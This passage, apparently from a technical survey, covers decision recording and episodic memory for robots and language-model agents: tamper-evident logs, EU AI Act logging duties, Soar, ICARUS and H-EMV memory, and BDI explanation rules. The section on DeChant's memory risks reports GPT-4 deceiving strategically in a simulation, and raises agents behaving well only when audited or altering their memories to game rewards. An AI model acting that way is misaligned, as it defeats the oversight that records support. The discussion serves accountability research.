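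### At the moment of decision or afterwards

Saving all this during a decision takes processing time, and the agent may have little to spare. A system can instead save only the situation and work out the reasons when someone asks, as Debrief did by rerunning its pilots' decisions. A rerun gives the right answer only if everything relevant is unchanged, including the software, the map and any random numbers. For example, when PUG chooses at random between two equally rated paths, a rerun could send the robot round the other side of the obstacle unless the recorder saved the choice.

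A person or a program can also infer an agent's reasons afterwards from an ordinary log. Wang and colleagues keep such inferences separate from records by labelling each link in a trace with its origin. "Instrumented" links come from the running software, "inferred" links from later judgement, and "declared" links from the agent's own report, which they consider the weakest of the three.

Recording a moment too late can produce a false explanation. When the robot decides to go home, it removes the depot from its list of goals. If the recorder copies the list after that, the record shows no remaining goals, and the robot would seem to have gone home because it had finished. The same error can occur if the recorder runs on time but saves a pointer to the list instead of a copy, because later changes to the list show up in the record. To avoid this, the recorder can copy the situation before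 the planner starts comparing options, save the ratings as the planner produces them, add the choice at the end, and file everything under one decision number.

Records are also incomplete when something that influenced the choice never reaches the recorder. For instance, a battery forecast may depend on air temperature, which a separate component reads and then discards. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose to prevent this by sending all of a robot's information through one central component that makes and explains the high-level decisions. Other components may exchange data directly only if the central one receives a copy at the same time.

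Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and heads for waypoint C instead of B because it believes an obstacle blocks the way. The explaining component stores the raw sensor data with the belief, so it can show the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle. With only the belief, the operator could learn why the rover changed course but not whether the belief was correct. The design had not yet been built, so it is unclear how well one component would handle all the data passing through a large robot.

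### How much to keep

A rough calculation shows which records take up the most storage. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, a draft standard for robot recorders, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) suggest saving sensor and motor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten. Their sample image takes 307,200 bytes. The other sizes below and the rate of one decision a minute are assumptions.

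| Content | Records in 8 hours | Bytes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 2,880 | 307,200 | 885 MB |
| Sensor and motor readings | 14,400 | 300 | 4.3 MB |
| Decision records | 480 | 2,000 | 1.0 MB |

The decision records take up about a thousandth of the space that the images do, so a designer who already stores images would save little by leaving out rejected options. But if the recorder kept every partial route, with 100,000 per decision at 100 bytes each, the same mission would produce 4.8 GB.

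The description of the situation is often the longest part of a decision record, and most of it repeats the previous record. An agent with 500 beliefs of 40 bytes each needs 20,000 bytes for a full snapshot, but only 200 to record five new beliefs. To reconstruct a past situation from recorded changes, software starts from the last full snapshot before it and applies each change in order. One lost change makes every later reconstruction wrong until the next snapshot. Taking snapshots at regular intervals and at each important decision limits these errors and takes little extra storage.

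Designers also have to choose between recording every step and recording only marked decisions. They might mark the points where the agent has several workable options, revises its plan or is about to do something it cannot undo. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar division, with full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. But marking requires someone to predict what will matter. If a robot drives for an hour on a false belief about its position, it makes no marked decision in that time, so the log would leave out the hour an investigator would want to see. A reasonable compromise is to keep a brief record of every step and a full record at the marked points.

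Large volumes of records are also hard for people to read. Brian Kuan, who develops a recorder for AI agents, described an example to Zorz (2026) in *Halo-record*. In July 2026, he said, an autonomous agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. According to Kuan, the company said that reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical and that it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Reading all the actions at one a minute would take a person about twelve days without a break.

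### Records that someone can edit

The operator of an agent usually holds its records and may be the party with most to lose from them. Hash-chaining makes edits visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and changing one character of the data gives a completely different fingerprint. In the prototype that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents, each record contains the fingerprint of the record before it, and the software computes the new fingerprint from both:

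hash of record *n* = SHA-256(record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1)

Each record stores a fingerprint of the previous record, computed with SHA-256, a standard hash function. The first record stores the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. If an operator later deletes "wait for the water to fall" from decision record 31, that record's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one stored in record 32. A checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first mismatch.

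An operator who controls the whole file can get round this by editing record 31 and recomputing every later fingerprint, which leaves a consistent chain. The operator can delete a whole day of records in the same way. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for AI agents, acknowledges that an auditor can detect such a rewrite only by comparing the chain with a fingerprint stored elsewhere. The usual remedy is an outside witness that regularly stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint. A witness controlled by the operator gives others little extra assurance. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, people who rely on an operator-run log still have to trust the operator.

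*VCT* (2026) traces tamper-evident logs to an older scheme by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey that combines hash chains with a key that keeps changing. The scheme is designed so that an intruder who takes over the computer cannot alter earlier entries unnoticed. It gives less protection against an operator who has held the keys from the beginning.

Even with an outside witness, an auditor cannot tell from the chain whether the agent left any actions unrecorded, or whether the records were true when the software wrote them. If a recorder copies the goals too late, the chain protects a false account. Missing records are a little easier to deal with. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running language-model agents, sets out which records each operation should leave and identifies any that are missing.

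Protecting a record can also conflict with privacy law, which may require an operator to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* computes its fingerprints from digests of the content, so the operator can erase the content and still verify the chain. An auditor can then confirm that a decision took place and what its outcome was, but loses any reasons in the erased content. Kuan's halo-record stores only fingerprints and a redacted summary of an action's arguments. A customer can use it to verify a copy of the data, but not to learn exactly what the agent sent.

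These methods add little overhead, yet few developers seem to use them. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no reports of tamper evidence or signatures in the monitoring and provenance systems among them. Their selection is not exhaustive, and commercial products have since begun to appear.

### What to capture from a language-model agent

A language-model agent has fewer structures to save than a planner. At each step, surrounding software assembles a text called the context, and the model generates the next action from it. A useful record needs at least four things:

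- The assembled context, exactly as the model received it, with its standing instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and items from memory. The surrounding software may shorten or drop older material, so a transcript of the whole conversation is no substitute.
- Every tool call with its arguments, and what came back, including errors.
- The model version and its settings, because the same context can lead a newer model to a different action.
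- The authority to act, meaning who gave the task, what permissions the agent had and who approved the step. When one agent passes work to another, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* would record the whole chain of delegation back to a person.

Saving the full context at every step is wasteful because most of it repeats. If the context grows by 8,000 bytes at each of 50 steps, full copies take 10.2 MB, while the additions alone take 0.4 MB. The recorder can save just the additions if it also notes whatever the software removed from the context.

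The fields for options and reasons are hard to fill. A list of the available tools shows what the agent could have done, but not which options it considered. Wang and colleagues classify any reasoning the model writes out as declared, because the model produced that text and it is not an observation of how the model reached the action. The presence of a document in the context does not show that it affected the action. The model may ignore a passage it cites or act on a remembered item it never mentions. The record gives firm evidence of what the model received and did, but the reasons must be inferred later.

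### The case for explicit provenance

Provenance is information about where something came from and what contributed to it. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can assign responsibility for an agent's actions without it. In their example, an agent breaks a regulation by combining add-on skills that each passed a separate safety review. Each supplier can blame another, and no record shows how the skills jointly produced the result. They want records that let people measure each party's contribution, trace it through the run and intervene before harm occurs.

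They define the contribution of a party *p* to a harm *ω* in a run *τ* as

*κ*(*p*, *ω*, *τ*) = Pr[*ω* | *τ*] − Pr[*ω* | *τ*₋*p*],

where *τ*₋*p* is the same run with that party's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. If the harm had a 60 per cent chance of happening as things stood, and 20 per cent without one supplier's skill, the supplier's contribution would be 0.4. Responsibility then rises with the contribution, provided the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The records must therefore show what each party knew, or should have known, as well as what the agent did.

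The second probability is hard to estimate because nobody observes the run that did not happen. Hu and colleagues call *κ* a theoretical anchor and suggest approximating it by replaying runs or removing parts of the system. Their experiments test something easier, whether monitors can warn that a run is close to failing. They converted runs from four sets of test tasks into step records with fields for metadata, observation, action, tool, arguments, result and status, and trained the monitors on those records. The monitors did much better than chance, which is good evidence that structured records can support early warning but weak evidence about responsibility, since a sign that predicts failure need not have caused it. The step records also have no field for rejected options.

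In one web-browsing task, a badly aimed search query received a risk score of 0.51, and Hu and colleagues assign part of the responsibility to the skill's developer for failing to set limits on searches. The record does not establish this, because the model might have written a poor query whatever limits the developer had set.

Hu and colleagues also consider the objection that detailed records across a whole supply chain would be expensive, favour rich companies and delay useful systems. They argue that a lack of trust holds back adoption more than anything else, citing business surveys and research on self-driving cars, but they do not estimate the cost. Their claim that responsible agents require provenance is also hard to reconcile with their own method, which can still name the responsible parties from a list of who supplied which component. The records add evidence of how much each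 party contributed, which is reason enough to keep them.

### Black boxes for robots

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that the box would crucially record the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, which applies ethical rules to the robot's choices, so that accident investigators could find out why the robot had decided wrongly.

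The 2022 draft standard is more modest. Its decision field holds a four-digit code and a reason. In the sample record, a robot's left turn has the code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected". Both the field and the reason within it are optional. Rejected options have no field of their own, although a manufacturer could put them in a custom one. When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest records. Each record has a checksum that reveals accidental damage, but someone who edits a record can hide the change by computing a new checksum.

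Winfield and colleagues let data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect what the robot does. They also want the recorder to help robots answer questions such as "Why did you just do that?", and acknowledge in a footnote that a robot consulting its own recorder would break the one-way rule. A designer could resolve this conflict by giving the robot a separate episodic memory for answering questions. Investigators could then compare its answers with the recorder's data.

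IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets graded levels of transparency for separate groups, including users and accident investigators. It does not prescribe one format for the records.

### The legal duty to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the Act also sets a minimum list of what to log, including the time of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. The list does not mention reasons or rejected options, so a provider could probably comply with a log much like the robot's three lines.

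Technical standards will fill in the details of what to record, but the drafts mostly call for information that helps find faults. *EU AI Act* (VDE, 2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists error codes, failed operations, retries, time stamps and component identifiers among the contents required by the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither this standard nor its European counterpart, EN 18229-1, was final.

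*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not meet the requirements of Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. This is the paper's own interpretation of the law. The paper proposes recording each transfer of authority, each human check and who was responsible for the final decision. An investigator could then see who was in charge at each point, but the records would not include the agent's reasons for its choices.

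*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation removed machinery, which includes many robots, from the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must write corresponding rules under the machinery regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

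Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. For some systems, the provider may therefore have lawfully deleted the log by the time someone asks about a decision made last year.

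## Keeping the memory searchable over long periods

Suppose the robot from the bridge mission has worked for a year and kept every decision record, and the supervisor asks, "Why did you skip the depot in May?" None of the records contains the word "skip", and hundreds may mention the depot. The robot has to turn the question into a cue, a partial description of the situation, and compare it with its stored episodes. The cue might combine the month, the goal of photographing the depot and a change of plan. If the cue retrieves a different mission, the robot will accurately explain an event the supervisor didn't ask about, and the supervisor may not notice.

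### Snapshots in Soar

Soar, like PUG, is a cognitive architecture. In *Enhancing intelligent agents with episodic memory*, Nuxoll and Laird (2012) describe the episodic memory they added to it. A Soar agent holds its view of the present in a working memory of small linked elements, such as "the square to the north is red". These elements cover what the agent senses, its goals and the actions it could take. Each time the agent acts, the episodic module stores a snapshot of them. To save space, it records only what has changed since the last snapshot.

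The agent does not choose what the module stores, because Nuxoll and Laird thought that choosing would interfere with its task and that an agent is unlikely to know which experiences will matter later. To retrieve an episode, the agent puts a few elements in a reserved area of working memory as a cue, for example to find the last time it saw a red square to the north. The module rebuilds the best match in a second reserved area, so that the agent does not mistake the memory for the present.

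Soar's *Episodic Memory*, a chapter of the current manual, gives the formula for scoring a match:

score = *b* × (number of matching elements) + (1 − *b*) × (their total activation)

Activation measures how recently and how often the agent has used an element. The developer sets the balance *b* to a value between 0 and 1. If several episodes share the highest score, Soar returns the most recent one.

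This rule can mislead an agent explaining itself. Suppose the robot turned round at the flood beyond the bridge and again at a second flood on the way home. Suppose also that *b* is 1, so only the number of matches counts. A cue of "river road", "flooded" and "turned round" scores 3 for both episodes, and Soar returns the second flood. Adding the goal of photographing the depot to the cue raises the first episode to 4 but leaves the second at 3, because the robot had dropped that goal by then. The agent can also list elements the episode should not contain, restrict the search to a period, or exclude an episode it has already seen.

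When an episode contains every element of the cue, Soar can check whether those elements are related as they are in the cue. If the cue describes a crate that is both red and heavy, an episode with a light red crate and a heavy blue one fails this check because neither crate is both. The agent receives the episode's time and match score along with the episode, so it could tell the supervisor that it had found only a partial match.

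Soar searches backwards from the most recent candidate episode and stops at the first full match. A cue that matches nothing can force it to inspect every episode, so "Have you ever driven through a flood?" may take longest to answer when the answer is no. *A Multi-Domain Evaluation of Scaling in a General Episodic Memory* (Derbinsky, 2012) examined whether the system could keep up with hours to days of real-time operation in games, robotics and other domains. The manual also reports a run of ten million stored episodes, but the agent was very simple and the test measured the time to store episodes, not to find them.

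After finding an episode, the agent can step to the next or the previous one. Nuxoll and Laird used this for prediction in a tank game. Their agent recalled a similar situation in which it had taken the action it was considering, then stepped through up to ten later episodes to see how the score changed. With experience, it learned to beat the hand-coded agent it was based on. A robot could step backward through its episodes to trace a failure to an earlier choice, but these experiments tested only how well the agents played.

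The snapshots also lack some of the information an explanation would need most. They include the actions the agent was considering, but cover only the top level of working memory. When Soar cannot choose between actions, it opens a temporary workspace below that level and removes it once the choice is made. The snapshots may therefore record the options but not the reasoning used to choose between them. By default, Soar also leaves out past cues and retrieved memories, because the snapshots would otherwise fill up with memories of memories. An agent that avoided a road because it remembered a flood there might have no record that the memory influenced its choice.

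*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) notes that only experimental versions of Soar have retrieved episodes without a cue. This limitation matters little in a debriefing, because the supervisor's question prompts the search.

### Whole events in ICARUS

Ménager and Choi (2016), in *A Robust Implementation of Episodic Memory for a Cognitive Architecture*, took a different approach for ICARUS, another cognitive architecture. Choi also co-wrote the 2017 proposal for explainable agency. They objected that a Soar episode captures a single moment, so an agent needs several to describe one event. They also said a Soar agent forgets events it only watched, although according to the current manual, developers can set Soar to store a snapshot on every decision cycle, whether or not the agent acts.

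ICARUS writes each state and action to a cache and counts how often it has seen each kind of situation. It creates an episode only after a significant event, meaning that it observed something it has rarely seen or that something it expected did not occur. It then searches the cache for the sequence of states and actions that led to the event and stores that sequence as the episode. If it cannot explain the event, it stores the event and its time so that it can try again when it has more knowledge.

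Langley and colleagues wanted an agent to remember anomalies like the flood, which the robot encountered where it had expected a dry road. But a robot that drives too close to a ladder every day would soon stop classing this as an anomaly, and after an accident an investigator would need the cache to discover the habit. Ménager and Choi kept the whole cache because they assumed their agents would not yet run for days or years.

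ICARUS arranges its episodes in a tree, with general ones near the top and particular ones at the bottom. For example, one person drops a glass and it breaks, and later another person does the same. ICARUS places a general episode above these two, in which anyone drops a glass and it breaks, and gives it a count of two. A search starts at the top and follows only the branches that match the cue. If nothing directly below the root matches, the situation is new and the search stops there, whereas such a cue can cause a long search in Soar. ICARUS can also return several matching episodes, so the robot could say whether it always turns back at floods.

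Ménager and Choi illustrated the design with a simulated world of boxes on two tables. They expected the design to be faster than Soar but had not yet measured how well it worked.

### A tree that a language model can search

Both architectures need a cue in the agent's own symbols, but a supervisor asks questions in ordinary language, and much of a robot's experience consists of images. A language model can answer such questions if it receives them together with a written history. It can be given the whole text of a short history, but as the text grows, the computation rises with the square of its length, and models become worse at using everything in it.

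Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, built H-EMV to avoid reading the whole history. It arranges a robot's experience in a tree, which from the bottom up contains:

- raw data, such as camera images, sound, joint positions, and the current action and goal;
- scene graphs, which list the objects in view and how they are placed, such as a cup on a table;
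- events, which begin when the scene or the action changes or someone speaks;
- goals, each covering the events that served it;
- summaries of longer periods, which a language model writes by grouping the items below until one entry covers the whole history.

At first, the language model that answers questions is given only the top entry. If asked where the milk was on Tuesday, it might open the entry for Tuesday, then the one for "tidied the kitchen". If no summary mentions the milk, it can run an image model on the stored pictures. It does this by writing short Python commands, and it can close branches that prove irrelevant. Unlike Soar, which searches with a fixed cue, the model can change the direction of its search as it reads.

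The team joined simulated household episodes into histories of different lengths, up to 100 episodes over nearly two months, and asked 100 questions at each length. The table compares H-EMV with a model that read the written history in one pass. Neither was given worked examples. Tokens are the word fragments a language model processes.

| Episodes | H-EMV: correct | H-EMV: tokens | One pass: correct | One pass: tokens |
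|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51% | 3,100 | 32% | 120,000 |
| 50 | 32% | 4,900 | 24% | 1,055,000 |
| 100 | 25% | 5,600 | history too long | history too long |

H-EMV needs hardly any more computation as the history grows, but only a quarter of its answers are fully correct at the longest setting. These tests gave both systems perfect knowledge of the objects and actions. When the systems had to work from images alone, a model that read the images directly did better on short histories, with 24 per cent of its answers correct at five episodes, compared with 9 per cent for H-EMV.

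On 3.3 hours of recordings from ARMAR-7, a humanoid household robot, H-EMV answered 33 per cent of 30 questions correctly with the Gemini model and 43 per cent with GPT-4o. The team examined the 20 answers from the Gemini version that were not fully correct and found that a search error had played a part in 19, typically because the model opened the wrong branch. Seven answers involved a fault in the tree itself, for instance a summary such as "performed various actions" that was too vague to show what was recorded beneath it.

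*REMem* (2026) uses a related method for language-model agents, linking time-stamped summaries and facts in a graph that a model searches in several steps. It outperformed memory systems such as Mem0 and HippoRAG 2 by 3.4 percentage points in recalling events and by 13.4 in reasoning across them.

### Learning what to forget

H-EMV builds its tree from a finished recording and never deletes anything. A working robot has to add to the tree as it runs, and without deletion the tree would keep growing. *Learning to Forget* (Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, H²-EMV, that builds the tree during operation and removes old entries.

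Whenever something new happens, a language model either adds it to the current group or starts another, and it can also revise earlier groups. In one example, once the robot has put a potato in a microwave, turned the microwave on and turned it off, the model merges the steps into "I cooked Potato_4 in the microwave". A separate rule based on time gaps stops the model from joining the end of one day to the start of the next just because the robot spent the night in the same place.

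Each entry gets an expiry date when the software creates it. By default, raw data last 15 minutes and goals last one day, and the highest summaries last longer. Once an entry has expired, a language model gives it a relevance factor *α*, and the software calculates

new expiry = old expiry + *α* × default lifetime.

Suppose a goal ended at 14:00 on Monday, so its entry expired at 14:00 on Tuesday, and the software checks it that night. If *α* is 3, the entry lasts until 14:00 on Friday. If *α* is 0, the software deletes it. The model can also keep an entry forever. A deleted entry leaves a placeholder with its time span, so the gap in the memory remains visible.

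The model judges relevance by a list of written rules and is instructed to forget anything no rule covers unless it is particularly important. Users can add to the rules through complaints. For example, if someone tells the robot that it should always remember which object it loads into the dishwasher, a language model adds this to an existing rule about which arm the robot uses to unload the dishwasher. The rules also affect what the summaries include. Because the rules are in plain language, a person can read and correct them, though the language model that edits them may invent or drop a rule.

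Bärmann and colleagues tested the system in two rounds. They picked an action or object that appeared at least twice in a history, far apart in time, and asked about its first appearance only after the details should have expired. Regardless of the robot's answer, they told it to always remember such things, then asked again after the last appearance. They ran the test on simulated households and on 20.5 hours of recordings from ARMAR-7. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers in each round.

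| System | 5 simulated episodes | 25 simulated episodes | ARMAR-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H²-EMV | 20 → 34 | 14 → 20 | 12 → 20 |
| H²-EMV without learned rules | 20 → 14 | 24 → 22 | 8 → 14 |
| H²-EMV without forgetting or learned rules | 48 → 28 | 26 → 22 | 36 → 22 |
| H-EMV, which keeps everything | 58 → 44 | 42 → 22 | 32 → 44 |
| Plain list of goals, keeping everything | 54 → 58 | 70 → 72 | not tested |

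The headline results are a 45 per cent smaller memory, 35 per cent less computation per query and a rise in accuracy from 20 to 34 per cent between the first and second rounds, a relative gain of 70 per cent. All three match the five-episode simulation. The savings are relative to H-EMV, which has to build its tree when someone asks a question. The memory figure counts entries at the level of goals and above, not bytes. The same comparison on ARMAR-7 gives a memory about 11 per cent smaller and 25 per cent less computation per query. Total computation goes up because a language model has to process every observation and every expired entry, but the robot can do much of that work at night.

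Feedback clearly helped in the short simulation, where accuracy fell without it, but the evidence from longer histories is weaker. With 25 episodes, the version that learned nothing was slightly ahead even in the second round, and on ARMAR-7, correct answers rose from six to ten out of fifty.

In the first round's short simulation, forgetting cut correct answers from 48 to 20 per cent, as expected, since the questions were designed to ask for expired details. Even after the feedback, the software had deleted all the low-level details behind 64 per cent of the second-round questions, though it could sometimes still answer from a summary.

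As with H-EMV, Bärmann and colleagues found that most failures were retrieval errors, in which the tree held the answer but the model did not find it. For example, the robot might report an earlier occasion when asked when something last happened. They based this finding on reading the answers. Retrieval errors can hardly explain the first round, when the test ensured that the details were gone, but the finding suggests that keeping more would not be enough without a better search. The plain list of goals did far better on 25 episodes, with 72 per cent correct in the second round, but used 3.6 times as many tokens per query as H²-EMV.

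The system also ran live on ARMAR-7 for several weeks. New events took 47 seconds on average to reach the tree, and 7.2 minutes at worst. In one conversation, a user asked whether the robot had reached the fridge, and it correctly said no. When the user asked why not, it replied that it had never tried. This answer was wrong because each question started a separate search. When the user asked both questions together, the robot said that it had stopped on the way and that the reason "is not documented in the available history", which was probably the best answer it could give without a record of the reason.

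### What forgetting costs an investigator

H²-EMV learns that a detail matters when someone asks for it and it has already been deleted. That is tolerable for lost keys, because the user will probably lose them again and the new rule will help then. But an investigator usually asks about something that happened once, and a new rule can't recover the deleted record. The household's rules are also a poor guide to what an investigator will need. They may keep a record of which arm the robot used for the dishwasher but not of its brush against a hot pan, if nobody thought that important until a child was burned a week later.

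Summaries cannot replace the deleted details. Bärmann and colleagues warn that an object misrecognised at the bottom of the tree can also appear in the summaries above. An investigator can check the image until it expires, but after that cannot tell a summary that mentions the wrong object from a correct one. A memory that deletes most goals after a day also could not meet the six-month minimum that the EU AI Act normally sets for keeping logs.

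Decision records are much smaller than camera images, so storage space is a weak reason to delete them. A designer could keep every decision record and eventually delete most images, perhaps keeping those from shortly before each important choice.

Search is a better reason to forget, because old entries give the model more chances to pick the wrong one. Without forgetting or learned rules, accuracy in the short simulation fell from 48 to 28 per cent as the history grew. But the robot can remove an entry from its everyday index and still keep it on disk. It could search a small recent memory when someone asks about the keys, and an investigator could run a slower, more computationally intensive search of the full archive. Bärmann and colleagues did not test this, though the result for the plain list suggests that the extra computation could be worthwhile.

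### The risks of remembering

A full archive also has dangers. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks*, DeChant (2025) argues that researchers should study these dangers before episodic memories become widespread. DeChant also worked on H-EMV and does not oppose giving agents a memory.

Memory could also help an agent deceive people. An agent can deny everything without any memory, but to keep up a complicated lie it must remember what it did and what it has told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to act illegally in a simulation, deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is only indirect evidence, since notes made during one task are a crude substitute for a memory of past events.

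An agent may also remember things people want kept private. One member of a household could use a robot to spy on the others, and companies or governments could search its memories. Agents may also reuse memories in unexpected ways. In DeChant's example, a robot sees its owner fetch sugar from a neighbour's flat. Later, when it needs sugar for baking, it walks in without asking because it never understood that the neighbour had given permission. An agent that remembers past safety audits could also learn when they happen or what they test, and behave well only when tested. DeChant acknowledged in 2025 that many of these risks had not yet appeared in deployed systems.

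DeChant sets several benefits against these risks. People cannot watch everything an agent does, so they will have to rely on its memory to monitor it, and inspecting that memory could show whether someone has misused the agent. Explaining why an agent did something also requires an accurate history of what it did. A final benefit is that an agent's history may be the easiest information to keep from it, because an agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but its own past is not published anywhere.

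DeChant proposes four safeguards:

1. People can interpret the memories, either directly or through reliable summaries and answers.
2. Users can add and delete memories.
3. The memories are in a form that users can separate from the rest of the system.
4. The agent cannot add, delete or change memories once they have formed.

The fourth is there because an agent whose reward depends on its own report could score better by altering its memory than by improving its behaviour. On a strict reading, it rules out the automatic forgetting in H²-EMV, where a language model inside the robot's software decides what to delete. A fixed expiry date set by people would comply. A system in which the model only proposes deletions and a person approves them might also comply, although few users would want to review the robot's records every evening.

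DeChant admits that the second and fourth safeguards conflict. The second is more troubling for accountability because it lets users delete evidence of accidents they caused. It also lets them add episodes that never happened to the agent, which DeChant suggests as a way to teach it good or bad examples. An agent that mistook such an episode for its own past would unknowingly give a false report. Added memories therefore need a permanent label, and investigators need a copy that neither the user nor the agent can change.

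Three of the four risks arise because the agent can consult its memory while it acts. To explain itself, it needs the memory only when someone asks. A designer could therefore let only the component that answers questions read the full history, and give the planner just the episodes it needs. The agent would lose some of the benefit that Nuxoll and Laird's tank gained from experience, and the privacy risk would remain, since the full history would still exist.

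## Reading reasons from goals and plans

When a robot has found the right episode in its memory, it still has to pick out the reasons. This is easiest for agents whose programs consist of beliefs and goals. Programmers give a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent initial beliefs, goals and a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger (often a new goal), a condition that the agent's beliefs must meet, and a list of steps, which may include further goals. When a trigger matches several plans, the agent discards those whose conditions fail, selects one of the rest and commits to it. The plans it has committed to are its intentions.

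The program uses the agent's beliefs and goals every time it selects a plan, so software can report them as reasons without inventing an explanation afterwards. Most methods for doing this need a description of how the agent's goals and plans fit together.

### The goal-plan tree

A goal-plan tree sets out the ways in which an agent can reach a goal. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, defines it in three lines:

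*GT* ::= (action name, *Pre*, *Post*) | (goal name, *Type*, *Child*⁺)

*Child* ::= (*Cond*, *GT*)

*Type* ::= all | seq | one | sone | xone

The vertical bar means "or", and the plus sign means "one or more". A tree is either a single action or a goal with at least one child, and each child is a smaller tree with a condition on its branch. An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. A goal's type determines what the agent does with the children and also affects the explanation.

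| Type | What the agent does | What it can report about the children it did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| all | every child, in any order | nothing, as there was no choice |
| seq | every child, in the listed order | nothing, as there was no choice |
| one | any one child whose condition holds | which were ruled out, and which were open but less preferred |
| sone | the first child in the list whose condition holds | which earlier ones were ruled out |
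| xone | the only child whose condition can hold | nothing, as the true condition rules out the rest |

Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. The kitchen machine is free but makes poor coffee and needs a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has a better machine in her office, and a shop sells good coffee at a price. The tree looks like this, with conditions after "if":

- get coffee (*one*)
  - if a staff card is available: get kitchen coffee (*seq*)
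    - get a staff card (*one*)
      - if the agent has its own card: get own card
      - if a colleague is available: get a colleague's card
    - go to the kitchen
    - get coffee from the machine
  - if Ann is in her office: get office coffee (*seq*)
    - go to the office, get a coffee pod, get coffee
  - if the agent has money: get shop coffee (*seq*)
    - go to the shop, pay, get coffee

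### The extraction rules

*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, describes how to turn such a tree and an execution trace into an explanation. The explanation is a set of factors, most of them desires, beliefs or valuings, which are the three kinds of reason people give for their own intentional acts. Winikoff's 2026 version uses the following rules to explain an action.

- Each goal above the action in the tree gives a desire, unless the goal is a choice (*one*, *sone* or *xone*). Winikoff leaves choices out because the option below is more specific: "I want office coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee".
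- Each precondition of the action, and of the actions before it, gives a belief. The rule skips any precondition that an earlier step was bound to bring about. An agent that bought coffee does not report that it was at the shop, because it had just gone there.
- Each condition on the branches leading down to the action gives a belief, such as "I had money".
- At each choice on the way down, options whose conditions failed give beliefs, such as "Ann was not in her office". For a *sone* goal this covers only options listed before the chosen one, and for an *xone* goal it covers none.
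- At each *one* goal on the way down, options that were open but not taken give valuings. If the agent had money but went to the kitchen, the rule concludes that it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The earlier work includes two more kinds of factor. The first links an action to a later action that depends on it, as in "I went to the kitchen in order to get coffee there". The second covers failed attempts. For example, if the agent finds that Ann has left her office and goes to the shop instead, it can say that it tried to get coffee from her and failed.

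### Six reasons for fetching a card

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee from the machine. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was not in her office. If someone asks "Why did you get your own card?", the rules give six factors. The last column shows what happens to each factor if the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?"

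| Factor | What produces it | With the contrastive question |
|---|---|---|
| Desire: get kitchen coffee | a goal above the action that is not a choice | removed, because a colleague's card would serve the same goal |
| Belief: I have my own card | the action's precondition, and also its branch condition | kept |
| Belief: a staff card is available | the condition on the kitchen branch | removed, because both actions lie on that branch |
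| Belief: Ann is not in her office | an option ruled out at "get coffee" | removed, because that choice came before the choice of card |
| Valuing: my own card over a colleague's | an option left open at "get a staff card" | kept, because this is where the two actions part |
| Valuing: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | an option left open at "get coffee" | removed, because that choice came before the choice of card |

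The two remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using that card to borrowing one. "Get coffee" and "get a staff card" are both choices, so they produce no desires in either case.

Winikoff treats a contrastive question, "Why X instead of F?", as a filter on the full answer. The filter finds the lowest goal above both X and F (the foil), where the agent chose between them. It keeps the ruled-out options and valuings from that goal and from any choices between it and X, and discards those from higher up. It also discards desires and branch conditions that X and F share.

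The explanation also leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions. The full answer to "Why did you get coffee from the machine?" includes the agent having its own card, since it could not have fetched the card otherwise. Winikoff argues that someone who asks about the machine rather than the card was not surprised by anything the agent did earlier. This rests on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which people keep what they say relevant and no longer than necessary. The argument works less well for an investigator, who may ask about the last action before an accident without having accepted the earlier ones.

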